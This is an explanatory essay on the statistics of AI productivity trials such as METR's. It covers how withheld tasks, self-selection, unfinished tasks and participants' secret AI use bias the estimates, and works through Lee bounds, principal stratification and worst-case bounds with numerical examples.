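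Kelly and colleagues warn that participants assigned to work without AI are likely to use it anyway in online studies, because AI tools are freely available. Cruces and colleagues checked for this with software that recorded when participants left the page and saved a copy of each answer every minute. In the group without AI, 31% left the page during the task. The researchers searched those participants' drafts for direct evidence of AI use, such as pieces of a chatbot conversation, and for sudden jumps in word count. They concluded that 13% of the whole group without AI had probably used it. This method would miss a person who used a chatbot on a phone and typed out the answer without leaving the page.

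Only 84% of the other group used the assistant, so the two groups differed by about 70 percentage points in their use of AI, rather than 100. If AI helped everyone equally, the measured difference would be about 70% of the effect of using it. Cruces and colleagues call their estimates conservative relative to what they would find with a control group that had no access to AI.

When AI slows people down, secretly using it on no-AI tasks hides some of the slowdown. Becker and colleagues found three violations in METR's first trial, at least one of which looked accidental, and these probably made the measured slowdown slightly smaller.

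The estimate can even change sign if developers break the no-AI rule selectively. For example, a study might have equal numbers of two kinds of task, all of which take 10 hours by hand. AI cuts one kind to 6 hours and raises the other to 12. Developers who use AI on every task where it is allowed will average 9 hours on those tasks, an hour less than by hand. But if they also secretly use AI on the no-AI tasks that it speeds up, the no-AI average will be 8 hours, and AI will appear to add an hour.

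### Choosing by expected savings

Developers decide which tasks to withhold based on a forecast of how much time AI would save. The economist A. D. Roy described a similar choice in 1951. In his example, people with different skills chose hunting or fishing, whichever would earn them more, so the hunters' average income doesn't show what the fishers would have earned by hunting. Economists now call this the Roy model of self-selection.

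Andrews and Oster mention fitting a Roy model to people's decisions about whether to join a trial, but they note that such decisions are often hard to model. A simple version for METR's tasks shows what the bias depends on. Submitting a task carries an even chance of having to do it by hand, so a developer would submit it if:

benefit of submitting ≥ ½ × (value of an hour × forecast hours saved + dislike of doing the task by hand)

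The benefit of submitting a task includes METR's pay and any wish to help with the research. If a task would take 20 hours by hand and two with AI, and there is an even chance of having to do it by hand, the expected loss is nine hours. If the benefits and the dislike of working without AI are similar for every task, developers will withhold the tasks on which they expect AI to save the most time.

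Withholding tasks biases the estimate downwards even if the developer's forecasts are inaccurate, as long as they put the tasks in roughly the right order. Suppose the developer with ten tasks expects AI to save five hours on each of the six tasks where it actually saves one, and nine hours on each of the four where it saves eight. These forecasts are far too optimistic and may lead the developer to withhold more tasks than accurate forecasts would, but the developer will still start with the four on which AI helps most.

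The same reasoning applies to enrolment. If the people who expect the most from AI really do gain the most, their refusal to join lowers the average time saving among participants, but it makes no difference if their enthusiasm is unrelated to how much time AI saves them.

### When the bias reverses

A developer might withhold tasks for reasons other than time. Suppose four of the six tasks that AI cuts only from 10 hours to 9 are tedious, and AI makes them much more pleasant. The developer withholds those four and submits the other six, including all four that AI cuts to 2 hours. The submitted tasks take 60 hours by hand and 26 hours with AI, so the trial measures a speed factor of 2.31×, while the true figure for the full list is 1.61×. The covariance is now positive, and the trial overestimates the average saving by 1.9 hours.

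This is plausible because some developers in METR's first trial found that working with AI took less effort, even though it slowed the group down on average.

The bias can also reverse when every forecast is perfect. If AI cuts five short tasks from an hour to 12 minutes each and five long tasks from 20 hours to 10 each, a developer who wants to avoid losing many hours would withhold the long tasks. Working without AI would add 10 hours to each long task but only 48 minutes to each short one. The trial's speed factor would then be 5×, whereas the true figure for all ten tasks is 2.06× in total hours or 3.16× using log times. The trial would overestimate the speed factor but underestimate the average number of hours saved per task (0.8 instead of 5.4), so the direction of the bias depends on which measure it reports.

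Enrolment can bias the estimate in either direction too. People who expect little from AI may not bother to join a study about it. In the first trial, METR gave most developers a subscription to Cursor and trained them to use it, which might have appealed to people curious about AI. If sceptics and enthusiasts both stay away, the average uplift among those who join could be too high or too low.

### Is METR's estimate a lower bound?

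METR says its second estimate is likely "a lower-bound on the true productivity effects of AI on these developers". Taken literally, the claim covers only the developers who took part. Other people's refusal to join can't bias an estimate for that group, so the claim depends mainly on the tasks participants withheld. A lower bound for open-source developers in general would also require that those who refused gain more from AI than those who joined.

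According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), developers avoided this work because they expected AI to speed it up. The claim therefore depends on how well developers can predict which tasks AI will speed up.

In the first trial, developers' forecasts seem to have been informative about how much time AI would save, since the slowdown shrank as the forecast saving rose. Becker and colleagues checked this both across developers and within each developer's own tasks. The comparison within developers matters more here, because developers who withhold tasks are choosing among their own. Forecast times also correlated with actual times, at 0.64 when AI was allowed and 0.59 when it was not. This is weaker support for METR's claim, because someone can predict the length of a task well without knowing how much AI will shorten it.

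TFD's reanalysis of the second trial supports the same conclusion. TFD estimated that AI cut completion time by 12% (1.14×) on tasks where developers had forecast a saving of at least an hour, and by 5% (1.05×) on the rest. This also counts against the reversal in which developers withhold long tasks with small proportional savings, because the tasks with larger forecast savings in hours also had larger percentage savings. But the evidence is weak, because TFD tried several approaches, chose a cutoff that made the difference larger, and gave no confidence intervals. Developers also seem to have been too optimistic about tasks in the first group, since a 12% saving amounts to an hour only if the task would take more than eight hours without AI.

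Both analyses cover only tasks that developers submitted. METR's argument requires the pattern to continue among the tasks developers withheld, where expectations were probably even higher. It may well continue, but the submitted tasks can't confirm it.

There is less evidence about whether enthusiastic people gain more. In the first trial, Becker and colleagues found no meaningful difference in the effect of AI between developers with and without previous experience of Cursor. Only one developer appeared to have used it for more than 50 hours, and that person took about 25% less time with AI (a 1.33× speedup). After the paper appeared online, a second developer told the researchers that they had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the trial. This developer was slower with AI, and the estimated effect for the two together is roughly zero. That is still better than the average slowdown,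 but two people are too few to show that heavy users benefit more. Developers who said they had experimented with AI or used it as much as possible were slowed somewhat more than those who used it normally, although the researchers saw no clear effect.

Even if avoidance always biases the estimate downwards, an estimate from a particular set of tasks can still be too high by chance. The true effect could therefore be lower than METR's estimates, and the data don't rule out a small slowdown.

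METR's claim is a reasonable judgment about the likely direction of the bias from withheld tasks. Unfinished tasks and secret AI use would probably bias the estimate in the same direction if AI now saves time. For the developers who refused to join, little supports the claim beyond their own expectations.

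## What can be recovered when assigned tasks are left unfinished?

Researchers know which assigned tasks developers left unfinished, so they can count how many are missing from each condition. They can use these counts to bound the effect of AI for some of the tasks, but not to work out how long an abandoned task would have taken.

### Four kinds of task

Medical researchers face the same problem when patients die before anyone can measure their quality of life. Rubin (2006), in *Causal Inference Through Potential Outcomes and Principal Stratification*, approaches it with a framework that he and Constantine Frangakis introduced in 2002. Principal stratification groups patients by what would happen to them under each treatment: whether they would survive with the drug, and whether they would survive without it. Each group is a principal stratum. Tasks fall into similar groups, with finishing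 in place of survival:

| Kind of task | If AI is allowed | If AI is banned | Completion times that exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished either way | Finished | Finished | Both |
| Finished only with AI | Finished | Abandoned | With AI |
| Finished only without AI | Abandoned | Finished | Without AI |
| Never finished | Abandoned | Abandoned | Neither |

A task's kind describes what the developer would do with it in each condition, so the random draw cannot change it. Both conditions therefore get the same mix of the four kinds, on average. But nobody can see which kind a particular task is. A task that a developer finishes with AI might be one they would also have finished by hand, or one they would have abandoned.

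Comparing finished tasks can mislead because the finished AI-allowed tasks include some that would go unfinished without AI, and the finished no-AI tasks include some that would go unfinished with it. Rubin illustrates the problem with an invented drug trial. 20% of patients would survive either way, and the drug raises their average quality-of-life score from 700 to 900. Another 40% would survive only with the drug, with an average score of 600, and 20% would survive only without it, with an average score of 800. The rest would die regardless. Survivors average 700 with the drug and 750 without it, so the drug appears to reduce quality of life, even though it raises the average score by 200 among patients who would survive either way, the only group in which both scores exist.

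Rubin argues that a dead patient's quality of life is undefined rather than unrecorded. Whether this applies to an abandoned task depends on why the developer stopped. Someone who gives up on a tedious 20-hour job after an hour might have finished it for more money, so it makes sense to ask how long it would have taken. But if the developer lacked the knowledge to do the job at all, there may be no completion time without AI to estimate. Any uplift figure that included the task would then depend on how many hours researchers chose to assign to it. Principal stratification avoids that choice by estimating time saved only for tasks that would be finished with or without AI.

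### Trimming the finished tasks

Lee (2008), in *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection*, developed a way to put bounds on the effect for this group. He studied whether Job Corps, a US training programme for disadvantaged young people, raised wages. The programme was evaluated in a randomized trial, but only people with jobs had wages to compare, and the training could affect who had a job. His bounds, known as trimming bounds or Lee bounds, also work for completion times.

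Take an invented trial with ten tasks in each condition, and ignore chance variation. When AI is allowed, developers finish all ten tasks, in 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 hours, for an average of 5.5. Without AI they finish eight, in 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 10 and 13 hours, for an average of 7. Comparing the finished tasks gives an effect of −1.5 hours (1.27×). Lee's method goes as follows:

1. Assume that allowing AI never stops a developer from finishing a task they would have finished by hand. This assumption is called monotonicity. It means that no tasks are finished only without AI.
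2. The eight finished no-AI tasks must then all be tasks that developers would finish either way. Their average of 7 hours is therefore the time without AI for this group.
3. Both conditions have the same mix of tasks, so eight of the ten AI-allowed tasks are also finished either way. The other two are finished only with AI.
4. Nobody knows which two these are, so try both extremes. If they are the slowest, which took 9 and 10 hours, the remaining eight average 4.5 hours and the effect is −2.5 hours. If they are the fastest, which took 1 and 2 hours, the remaining eight average 6.5 hours and the effect is −0.5 hours.

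For tasks that would be finished with or without AI, the effect must lie between −0.5 and −2.5 hours, a speed factor between 1.08× and 1.56×. Lee proves that no narrower limits are possible without more data or further assumptions. The method also works for log times, because taking logarithms doesn't change which tasks are fastest or slowest. Using log times gives a speed factor between 1.05× and 1.69×.

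In general, the share of finished AI-allowed tasks to trim is:

(completion rate with AI − completion rate without AI) ÷ completion rate with AI

The width of the bounds therefore depends on the difference between the completion rates, so the bounds can be narrow even when many outcomes are missing. In Lee's data, about 54% of people had no wage in the 90th week after random assignment. His bounds on the wage effect still ran from 4.2% to 4.3%, because employment rates in the two groups were almost equal.

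An older method, by Joel Horowitz and Charles Manski, does not assume monotonicity. It fills in every missing outcome with the lowest or highest possible value. When Lee applied it to wages in week 208, the effect could have been anywhere from −75% to +80%. The method is harder to use for completion times, which have no obvious maximum. If each of the two abandoned tasks in the invented trial could have taken up to 40 hours, the average without AI would be between 5.6 and 13.6 hours, and the effect would be between −8.1 and −0.1 hours. That range is much wider than Lee's, but it covers all ten tasks, including the two that his bounds leave out.

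### The tasks that the bounds leave out

The tasks left out may be the ones where AI helps most. The next table applies trimming bounds to the earlier example, in which AI cut half the tasks from 4 hours to 3 and the other half from 20 hours to 10.

| | Half of the long no-AI tasks abandoned | All of the long no-AI tasks abandoned |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison of finished tasks | −2.8 hours (1.44×) | +2.5 hours (0.62×) |
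| Trimming bounds | −4.0 to −1.7 hours (1.75× to 1.22×) | −1 to +6 hours (1.33× to 0.4×) |
| True effect for tasks finished either way | −4.0 hours (1.75×) | −1 hour (1.33×) |
| True effect for all tasks | −5.5 hours (1.85×) | −5.5 hours (1.85×) |

In both cases, the bounds correctly include the true effect for tasks that would be finished with or without AI. But neither range includes the effect for all tasks, because AI would have saved 10 hours on each abandoned task. When developers abandon all the long tasks, trimming prevents the false conclusion that AI slows people down, but it can't show how much time AI saves on those tasks.

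This limitation gets worse as people come to depend on AI, because fewer tasks would be finished both with and without it. A developer like the one in METR's second trial who finished none of their no-AI tasks might have no such tasks at all. *Causal inference with recurrent and competing events* raises the related objection that it is unclear how an effect for a principal stratum should guide decisions, because nobody knows who belongs to the stratum, and it may be small or even empty. An employer given a speed factor for "tasks finished either way" would have trouble picking those tasks out of next month's work.

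Researchers can partly avoid the problem by also reporting completion as an outcome. They know whether developers finished each assigned task, so they can compare completion rates without assuming monotonicity. In the invented trial, AI raises the completion rate from 80% to 100% and saves between half an hour and two and a half hours on tasks that developers would have finished without it. Reporting only the time saved would leave out the increase in completion. Researchers need to decide in advance what counts as finished, which could mean that the code works, that the developer has submitted it or that the project has accepted it.

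### When AI stops a developer from finishing

Monotonicity can fail if a developer gets stuck because of AI. For example, a developer asks an agent to fix a bug, and the agent makes tangled changes across a dozen files. After three hours, the developer undoes the changes and gives up. Working by hand, the developer would have found the bug in two hours. Monotonicity rules out tasks like this one, which the developer would finish only without AI.

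METR's rules made developers less likely to leave a task unfinished because of AI, since they could go back to working by hand even when AI was allowed. But a developer who has spent an afternoon on a failed attempt with AI may not want to start again. In METR's first trial, developers left six AI-allowed tasks unfinished, though nobody knows whether they would have finished them without AI.

In the invented trial, developers finished every AI-allowed task, so there can't be any tasks they would finish only without AI, and monotonicity must hold. It might not hold if they abandoned the 10-hour AI-allowed task. The remaining nine tasks average 5 hours, and trimming one of them under Lee's formula gives bounds of −2.5 to −1.5 hours. These bounds are narrower than before, even though another outcome is missing, because the completion rates are now closer together. If the developers would have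 finished the abandoned task without AI, monotonicity is false and the extra precision comes from wrongly assuming it.

Lee describes an alternative, by Junni Zhang and Rubin, that doesn't assume monotonicity. Developers left only one in ten AI-allowed tasks unfinished, so at most one task in ten can be finished only without AI. At least seven of the eight finished no-AI tasks must then be tasks finished either way, and so must at least seven of the nine finished AI-allowed tasks. The researcher therefore trims both groups:

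- For the largest possible saving, remove the two slowest AI-allowed tasks and the fastest no-AI task. The averages are 4 and 7.6 hours, and the effect is −3.6 hours.
- For the smallest possible saving, remove the two fastest AI-allowed tasks and the slowest no-AI task. The averages are 6 and 6.1 hours, and the effect is −0.1 hours.

The trimming method works only if the completion rates with and without AI add up to more than 100%. Otherwise, the tasks that would be finished either way could be so few that the method would trim everything.

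Rubin's drug example shows that falsely assuming monotonicity can produce bounds that exclude the true effect. The true effect for patients who survive either way is +200. The bounds without monotonicity are −200 to +200, which is correct but uninformative, and assuming monotonicity narrows them to −150 to 0.

Equal completion rates don't guarantee a fair comparison either. If developers abandon two tasks because they can't use AI and two different tasks because they followed misleading AI output, the completion rates match and Lee's formula trims nothing, even though the tasks finished with AI differ from those finished without it. Lee notes that monotonicity can't be tested with data on only assignment, completion and outcomes. Researchers would have to ask developers why they stopped, or look at recordings of their work.

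### Using forecasts to narrow the bounds

Information collected before random assignment can narrow the bounds. Suppose developers in the original invented trial forecast short times for half of the tasks in each condition and long times for the rest. With AI, the short-forecast tasks take 1 to 5 hours and the long-forecast tasks take 6 to 10. Without AI, developers finish all five short-forecast tasks but only three of the five long-forecast tasks.

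The two tasks to trim must now come from the five with long forecasts. The three that remain average either 7 or 9 hours. With the five short-forecast tasks, which average 3 hours, the overall average is either 4.5 or 5.25 hours. The bounds narrow from −2.5 and −0.5 hours to −2.5 and −1.75 hours (1.56× to 1.33×). Without the forecasts, a researcher had to allow that developers might have given up on tasks that AI would finish in an hour or two.

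Lee's version of this method can use only a few groups, because each group needs finished tasks in both conditions. *Generalized Lee Bounds* (Semenova, 2020) uses machine learning to draw on many characteristics at once. The better these characteristics predict the outcome, the narrower the bounds, and perfect prediction would shrink them to a single number. METR's forecasts would help narrow the bounds, but they are far from perfect predictors of how long tasks take.

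Semenova also weakens the monotonicity assumption. The weaker version permits AI access to make developers more likely to finish some types of task and less likely to finish others, as long as researchers can tell the types apart using measured characteristics. For instance, AI might help people finish work in an unfamiliar programming language but lead them to abandon work in a large, old codebase. Within each type, AI must still affect completion in only one direction.

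Semenova found that the original monotonicity assumption fails for Job Corps, which raised employment for some people and lowered it for others. Her bounds for the wage effect in week 90 are 4.0% to 4.6%. She also studied Oregon's lottery for Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The ordinary bounds were too wide to show whether coverage helped or harmed health, but hers showed improvements on every measure.

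The characteristics have to be measured before assignment. Rubin warns that later measurements don't help in the same way, because the treatment may have changed them. A developer's forecast is safe to use, but the number of bugs left after two hours is not, since AI may have affected it.

### Principal scores

Researchers can replace the range with a single estimate if they make one more assumption. A principal score is the probability that a task is of a particular kind, given its measured characteristics. *Principal stratification analysis using principal scores* (2016) describes how to use these scores as weights.

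In the invented trial, developers would have finished every completed AI-allowed task with a short forecast even without AI, so each of these counts as one task. For completed AI-allowed tasks with long forecasts, the probability of this is 0.6, so each counts as 0.6 of a task. The weighted average time is 4.9 hours with AI and 7 hours without it, so the estimated effect is −2.1 hours (1.44×).

The extra assumption is called principal ignorability. Here it means that tasks with the same forecast take equally long with AI, on average, whether or not the developer would have finished them by hand. Feller, Mealli and Miratrix (2016) argue in *Principal Score Methods* that versions of this assumption are "quite strong in practice".

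This assumption seems especially doubtful for abandoned programming tasks. Two bugs might look alike beforehand, but one turns out to be much harder to fix. A developer working by hand is more likely to abandon the harder one, which would probably also take longer with AI. The weights don't account for this difference, so they would make AI look slower than it is on the tasks finished either way. If the two tasks finished only with AI took 9 and 10 hours, the true effect would be −2.5 hours rather than −2.1.

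Statisticians disagree about how much to rely on such assumptions. In *Comment on "Chasing shadows"*, Lu and Ding respond to a critique of how people have used principal stratification in clinical trials. They accept most of its criticisms of one earlier application and agree that researchers should examine whether their assumptions are plausible. For an AI trial, this is a good reason to report the trimming bounds next to any estimate from principal scores, so readers can see how much of the precision comes from the extra assumption.

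### Counting unfinished tasks as slow ones

Two other methods keep every assigned task in the analysis. One treats the completion time of an abandoned task as only partly observed, and the other ranks the task as slower than every finished one. The table compares their results for the invented trial, assuming that developers gave up on both unfinished tasks after nine hours.

| Method | Tasks covered | Effect | Main assumption |
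|---|---|---|---|
| Trimming bounds | Finished either way | −2.5 to −0.5 hours | AI never stops a task from being finished |
| Principal scores | Finished either way | −2.1 hours | Also, forecasts capture any difference in AI times between the two kinds of finished task |
| Censored durations | All | −2.4 hours | Abandoned tasks would have gone on like others still in progress |
| Slowest ranks | All | −2.0 hours, comparing medians | Abandoned tasks count as slower than the median |

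If a developer gives up after nine hours, the task would have taken more than nine hours. Statisticians call this a censored duration, and survival analysis offers standard ways to use it. In the invented trial, the two finished no-AI tasks that ran past nine hours took 10 and 13 hours, an average of 11.5. The usual method in effect assumes that the two abandoned tasks would have averaged 11.5 hours as well, which raises the average time without AI from 7 to 7.9 hours.

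That assumption is reasonable if an outside event, such as a fixed time limit, stopped the work. It's much less reasonable if the developer stopped because they didn't expect to finish soon. Those tasks would probably have taken longer than the others still in progress, so the method would underestimate the time without AI. Tasks abandoned early also add little information. If developers had abandoned both tasks after two hours, before finishing any others, the method would give the same 7-hour average as leaving them out.

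Treating abandoned tasks as censored also requires assuming that each one has a completion time that researchers would have seen if the developer had kept going. This assumption is often plausible for tedious work, but Rubin's objection that the time doesn't exist applies to work the developer couldn't have done at all.

Ranking the tasks by completion time, with abandoned tasks last, gives a median without requiring times for the abandoned ones. Two of the ten no-AI tasks were abandoned. The fifth and sixth tasks in the ranking took 7 and 8 hours, so the median is 7.5 hours. The median with AI is 5.5 hours, a difference of −2.0 hours (1.36×). The result is the same whether the abandoned tasks would have taken 14 hours or 400, or would never have been finished. They don't need to be slower than every finished task, as long as they are slower than the median. The method fails if developers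 abandon half or more of the tasks in a condition, because the median then depends on an unfinished task.

Ranking unfinished tasks below finished ones gives a result that mixes speed with completion. *Matching methods for truncation by death problems* (Zehavi and Nevo, 2021) describes combined outcomes of this type as giving only partial information. Ranking also requires judging that not finishing is worse than finishing slowly. Rubin objects to such judgments in medicine, where people may disagree about whether a very poor quality of life is better than death. The judgment seems easier to defend for an important bug fix than for a minor feature that a developer sensibly decided was not worth building by hand.

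Medians can also miss large savings on a few long tasks. If AI had cut the three slowest AI-allowed tasks to 6 hours each, the median would still be 5.5 hours. When task lengths vary a lot, it may be better to rank tasks by the ratio of actual time to forecast time, so that a task isn't ranked as slow just because it was big.

Researchers can avoid much of the problem by giving people a fixed amount of time and measuring how much they get done. *The Effects of GitHub Copilot on Computing Students' Programming Effectiveness* (2025) compares completion times only for the first task, the only one that every student finished. The students took 35% less time with Copilot (a 1.54× speedup). To measure overall progress, the study counts the automated tests that their code passed, which averaged 6.3 with Copilot and 4.2 without. Students who finish only part of the work still have a test score, so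 the comparison can include them.

### How AI trials have dealt with missing results

Early AI trials often compared only the people who finished. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* reports a trial in which 35 of the 45 programmers with Copilot finished the task and survey, as did 35 of the 50 without it. Those who finished took an average of 71 minutes with Copilot and 161 minutes without it, which is 56% less time, or a 2.26× speedup. The pay scale may have discouraged slow programmers from continuing, because the reward fell from $160 for finishing within half an hour to $20 for taking more than two and a half hours.

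The published averages are enough for a rough check. The completion rates were 78% with Copilot and 70% without, so Lee's formula trims 10% of the programmers who finished with Copilot. Even if those 10% had taken no time, the others would have averaged 79 minutes. Under monotonicity, Copilot reduced the average time of programmers who would finish either way by at least 51% (a 2.03× speedup), before allowing for chance. Chance adds more uncertainty here than the difference in completion rates, since the trial's confidence interval runs from a 21% reduction to an 89% reduction.

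*Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Noy and Zhang, 2023) reports Lee bounds for a trial of ChatGPT. Noy and Zhang gave 453 professionals two short writing tasks and let a randomly chosen half use ChatGPT on the second. More people dropped out of the ChatGPT group (11%) than the control group (6%), so the researcher trims the control group instead and assumes that being offered ChatGPT could only make people less likely to finish.

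The control group took an average of 27 minutes on the second task and the ChatGPT group took 17. Lee's formula trims about 5% of the control group. The bounds would include no effect only if the slowest 5% of that group had averaged more than three hours on a task designed to take 20 to 30 minutes. Noy and Zhang concluded that their results were highly robust to selective attrition, and this calculation supports that conclusion. They also argued that adjusting for each person's first task should eliminate any influence from dropouts. That is too strong, because the adjustment only accounts for differences that showed up in the first task.

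*Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026) reports a workplace trial in which dropout was a bigger problem. Working in pairs, 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap were asked to write a plan for adopting AI. Everyone had Microsoft Copilot. Half of the pairs could choose how to work, and the other half had to meet online, talk the plan through and have Copilot write a draft from the transcript. Of the pairs who could choose, 93 of 97 produced a document, compared with 71 of 97 in the other group.

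Among the pairs that produced a document, those following the procedure scored 5.0 points lower on a 22-point scale than those without it. Farach and colleagues trimmed 24% of the documents from the group without the procedure and obtained bounds of −7.0 to −3.3 points on the difference. Dropout alone is therefore unlikely to explain the lower scores. The monotonicity assumption is fairly safe, because only four of the 97 pairs without the procedure failed to produce a document, so few pairs could have needed the procedure to finish. But the pairs without the procedure worked in the morning and the pairs with it worked in the afternoon, and trimming can't separate the effect of the procedure from the effect of the time of day.

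In the same trial's individual writing task, many more people failed to hand in a document. Only 123 of 194 people in one group and 87 of 194 in the other handed one in. The bounds on the effect of the training given to one group ran from −1.6 to +1.9 points on a 20-point scale, so the training could have helped or harmed.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) uses a simpler form of trimming. It reports experiments in which people who had used AI did worse once they had to work without it. In one experiment, the AI group ended with two more participants than the control group. The researchers removed the two AI users with the lowest test scores, which left 83 people in each group, and the difference remained. This is like calculating only the Lee bound least favourable to their conclusion. The two match only if the groups began at the same size, because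 Lee's formula uses completion rates rather than the number who finished.

Researchers also need to keep information about the people who leave. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) reports Lee bounds for a trial of training against misinformation. The bounds assume that the longer training could only discourage people from finishing. The researchers could not use participants' backgrounds to narrow the bounds because 86 of the 91 people who dropped out had withdrawn through the recruitment website Prolific, which then hid their demographic details. In METR's first trial, by contrast, the researchers still had developers' forecasts for the unfinished tasks.

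## How much could missing developers and withheld tasks change the result?

Trimming bounds can account for tasks that developers abandon after randomization, but not for tasks they never submit. The method compares completion rates between the two conditions, and a withheld task is in neither. If developers finished every task they submitted, both rates would be 100% and Lee's formula would trim nothing, even if they had withheld half of their work.

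When developers stay out of a study or withhold tasks, the comparison between work with and without AI is still fair, but its result may not represent all developers and tasks. Behaghel, Crépon and colleagues (2015) write in *Please Call Again* that researchers can't avoid this kind of error if they see only the outcomes of people who responded. An estimate for all tasks therefore needs either an assumption about the missing work or new data on it.

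### Combining measured and missing work

Let m be the share of all tasks that are missing from the trial. If every task counts equally, the overall effect on log time is a weighted average:

overall effect = (1 − m) × effect on submitted tasks + m × effect on missing tasks

The same equation in speed factors is:

overall speed factor = (speed factor on submitted tasks)^(1 − m) × (speed factor on missing tasks)^m

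This splits the bias that the covariance formula describes into two unknowns that people can debate separately: how much work is missing and how much AI speeds up that work.

The missing share of tasks, m, includes both the tasks of developers who refuse to join and the tasks that participants withhold. If a quarter of all tasks belong to developers who refuse, and participants withhold a fifth of theirs, then m is 25% plus a fifth of the remaining 75%, or 40%.

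### Worst-case bounds

The worst-case method of Horowitz and Manski, which bounds a result by filling in missing outcomes with the lowest and then the highest possible values, can also cover tasks that never entered the trial. Manski (1988), in *Anatomy of the Selection Problem*, shows that the distance between the two bounds is the missing share multiplied by the range of possible values. His example is a survey of homeless people in Minneapolis. Interviewers spoke to 106 men in December 1985 and found 64 of them six months later, of whom 21 had a home. The share of all 106 men with a home was therefore between 20% (21 men), if none of the 42 missing men had found one, and 59% (63 men), if all of them had.

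This works because the outcome is yes or no. An AI trial could use a similar outcome, such as whether a task takes less than four hours. Suppose 40% of all tasks are missing, and 70% of the submitted AI-allowed tasks and 50% of the submitted no-AI tasks take less than four hours. Across all tasks, the share that take less than four hours is then 42% to 82% with AI and 30% to 70% without it, so the effect of AI is between −28 and +52 percentage points. This range is 80 points wide, twice the missing share, because a withheld task's outcome is unknown both with AI and without it.

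The logarithm of completion time has no lowest or highest value. Manski notes that the bounds on the average logarithm of wages run from minus infinity to infinity for the same reason. To get finite bounds on uplift, researchers have to assume a minimum and maximum speed factor for the missing tasks. The next table does this for the new developers in METR's second trial, whose submitted tasks took 4% less time with AI allowed (1.04×).

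| Assumed speed factor on missing tasks | Overall, if 20% are missing | Overall, if 40% are missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1× to 10× | 1.03× to 1.6× | 1.02× to 2.6× |
| 0.5× to 10× | 0.90× to 1.6× | 0.78× to 2.6× |
| 0.5× to 100× | 0.90× to 2.6× | 0.78× to 6.5× |
| No limits | Anything | Anything |

The upper bound depends mostly on the maximum speedup assumed, which the trial can't measure. The developer who avoided tasks that would take 20 hours by hand and two with AI described a 10× speedup, but that is one person's example, and the speedup on other missing tasks could be larger.

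### How much faster would the missing tasks have to be?

It may be more useful to pick an overall speed factor and calculate what speed factor on the missing tasks would produce it. For example, suppose the overall factor is 2×, 40% of tasks are missing, and the factor on the rest is 1.04×. On the log scale, the overall effect is 0.693 and the measured effect is 0.041. The submitted tasks contribute 0.6 × 0.041, or 0.024, so the missing tasks must contribute the remaining 0.669. Dividing that by their 40% share gives 1.67, which corresponds to a speed factor of 5.3×.

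The answer changes quickly with the missing share:

| Share of tasks missing | Needed for 1.5× overall | Needed for 2× overall | Needed for 3× overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40× | 709× | About 41,000× |
| 20% | 6.4× | 27× | 206× |
| 30% | 3.5× | 9.2× | 35× |
| 40% | 2.6× | 5.3× | 15× |
| 50% | 2.2× | 3.8× | 8.6× |
| 70% | 1.8× | 2.6× | 4.7× |

Sampling error affects the result much less than the missing share does. The 5.3× estimate ranges from 4.4× to 6.4× across the confidence interval for the new developers. Starting from the returning developers' estimate of 1.22× instead lowers it to 4.2×.

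The 5.3× speedup has to be the average across all the missing work, including tedious tasks and the ordinary tasks of developers who never joined. AI may barely speed up some of these tasks, so a 5.3× average is more extreme than it may sound next to a single task that takes 20 hours without AI and two with it.

The calculation is different for total hours. Suppose the missing tasks would take 40% of the hours if all the work were done by hand, and AI cuts the time for the rest by 4%. For every 100 hours of work by hand, the submitted tasks would still take 57.6 hours with AI. Even if AI did the missing tasks instantly, the overall speedup could not exceed 1.74×. A 2× speedup would require the missing tasks to make up at least 48% of the hours by hand, which could easily be true if developers withhold their longest tasks. If 40% of the tasks are missing and they are three times as long as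 the others, they make up two-thirds of the hours, and AI would need to speed them up by 3.7× to reach 2× overall.

### How many tasks are missing?

METR has no figure for m, because the 30% to 50% in its surveys is a share of developers, not of tasks.

Suppose all participants have the same number of tasks and 40% of them withhold some. If each of those participants withholds one task in ten, 4% of all tasks are missing, and an overall speed factor of 2× would require a factor of about 13 million on the missing tasks. If they each withhold half, 20% are missing and the required factor is 27×. For 40% to be missing, they would have to withhold all their tasks, and then they would not be in the trial. The missing share could be higher if the developers who withhold tasks also have more tasks than the others, which is possible because people who rely on AI may take on more work.

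Including the withheld tasks probably wouldn't by itself raise the typical uplift among METR's participants to 2× if every task counts equally. It could raise the uplift in total hours to 2× if those tasks were very long. For open-source developers in general, the estimate depends more on the developers who refused to join, and METR hasn't published how many did.

### Two reanalyses of METR's data

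In March 2026, TFD used the work that METR did observe to try to estimate the effect of the missing work. Across all the developers in the second trial, TFD found that tasks took 6% less time with AI allowed (1.06×). The estimates mentioned earlier, 12% for tasks with a large forecast saving and 5% for the rest, differ by seven percentage points. TFD also estimated the effect for each developer separately, and the largest was a 25% time saving (1.33×).

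TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that AI helped more with them. The adjustment goes roughly as follows:

1. Add the seven-point difference to the overall 6%, which gives 13% for the missing tasks. The average of the two is 9.5%.
2. Do the same for the developer with the largest effect. The average of 25% and 32% is 28.5%.
3. Average the two results. These rounded figures give 19%, and TFD reports 20% (1.25×).

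TFD uses values chosen to favour a large speedup, and presents the result as a rough way to think about selection rather than a best guess. The result is still not an upper bound. If half the work is missing and the rest shows a 1.06× speedup, an overall speedup of 1.25× implies about 1.5× on the missing half, and an overall speedup of 2× implies 3.8×. TFD's method can't produce a speedup as large as 3.8×, because it takes the missing effects from tasks that developers were willing to do without AI.

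A Bayesian reanalysis of METR's first trial estimates how much the result might change if someone ran a similar trial with other people and tasks. An ordinary confidence interval covers only chance variation within one trial, so the reanalysis adds a term for variation between trials. One trial contains no information about that variation, so the size of the term has to come from a prior, an assumption made before looking at the data. The reanalysis based its priors on collections of randomized trials in medicine and economics, where several trials had addressed the same question.

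With the economics prior, the average effect of AI could plausibly range from 55% less time (2.2× the speed) to 193% more (0.34×). With the medical prior, the range is from 37% less time (1.6×) to 132% more (0.43×). METR's own interval was 2% to 39% more time. The probability that AI slowed developers down on average was between 66% and 79%, depending on the prior.

These ranges are a useful warning against treating 16 developers as representative. But their width comes mainly from the priors, and nobody knows whether trials of AI tools vary as much as trials of medicines. According to the reanalysis, they may vary more. Its model also treats differences between trials as equally likely to raise or lower the result, whereas avoidance probably makes AI look less useful, so the model widens the interval without correcting for the missing work.

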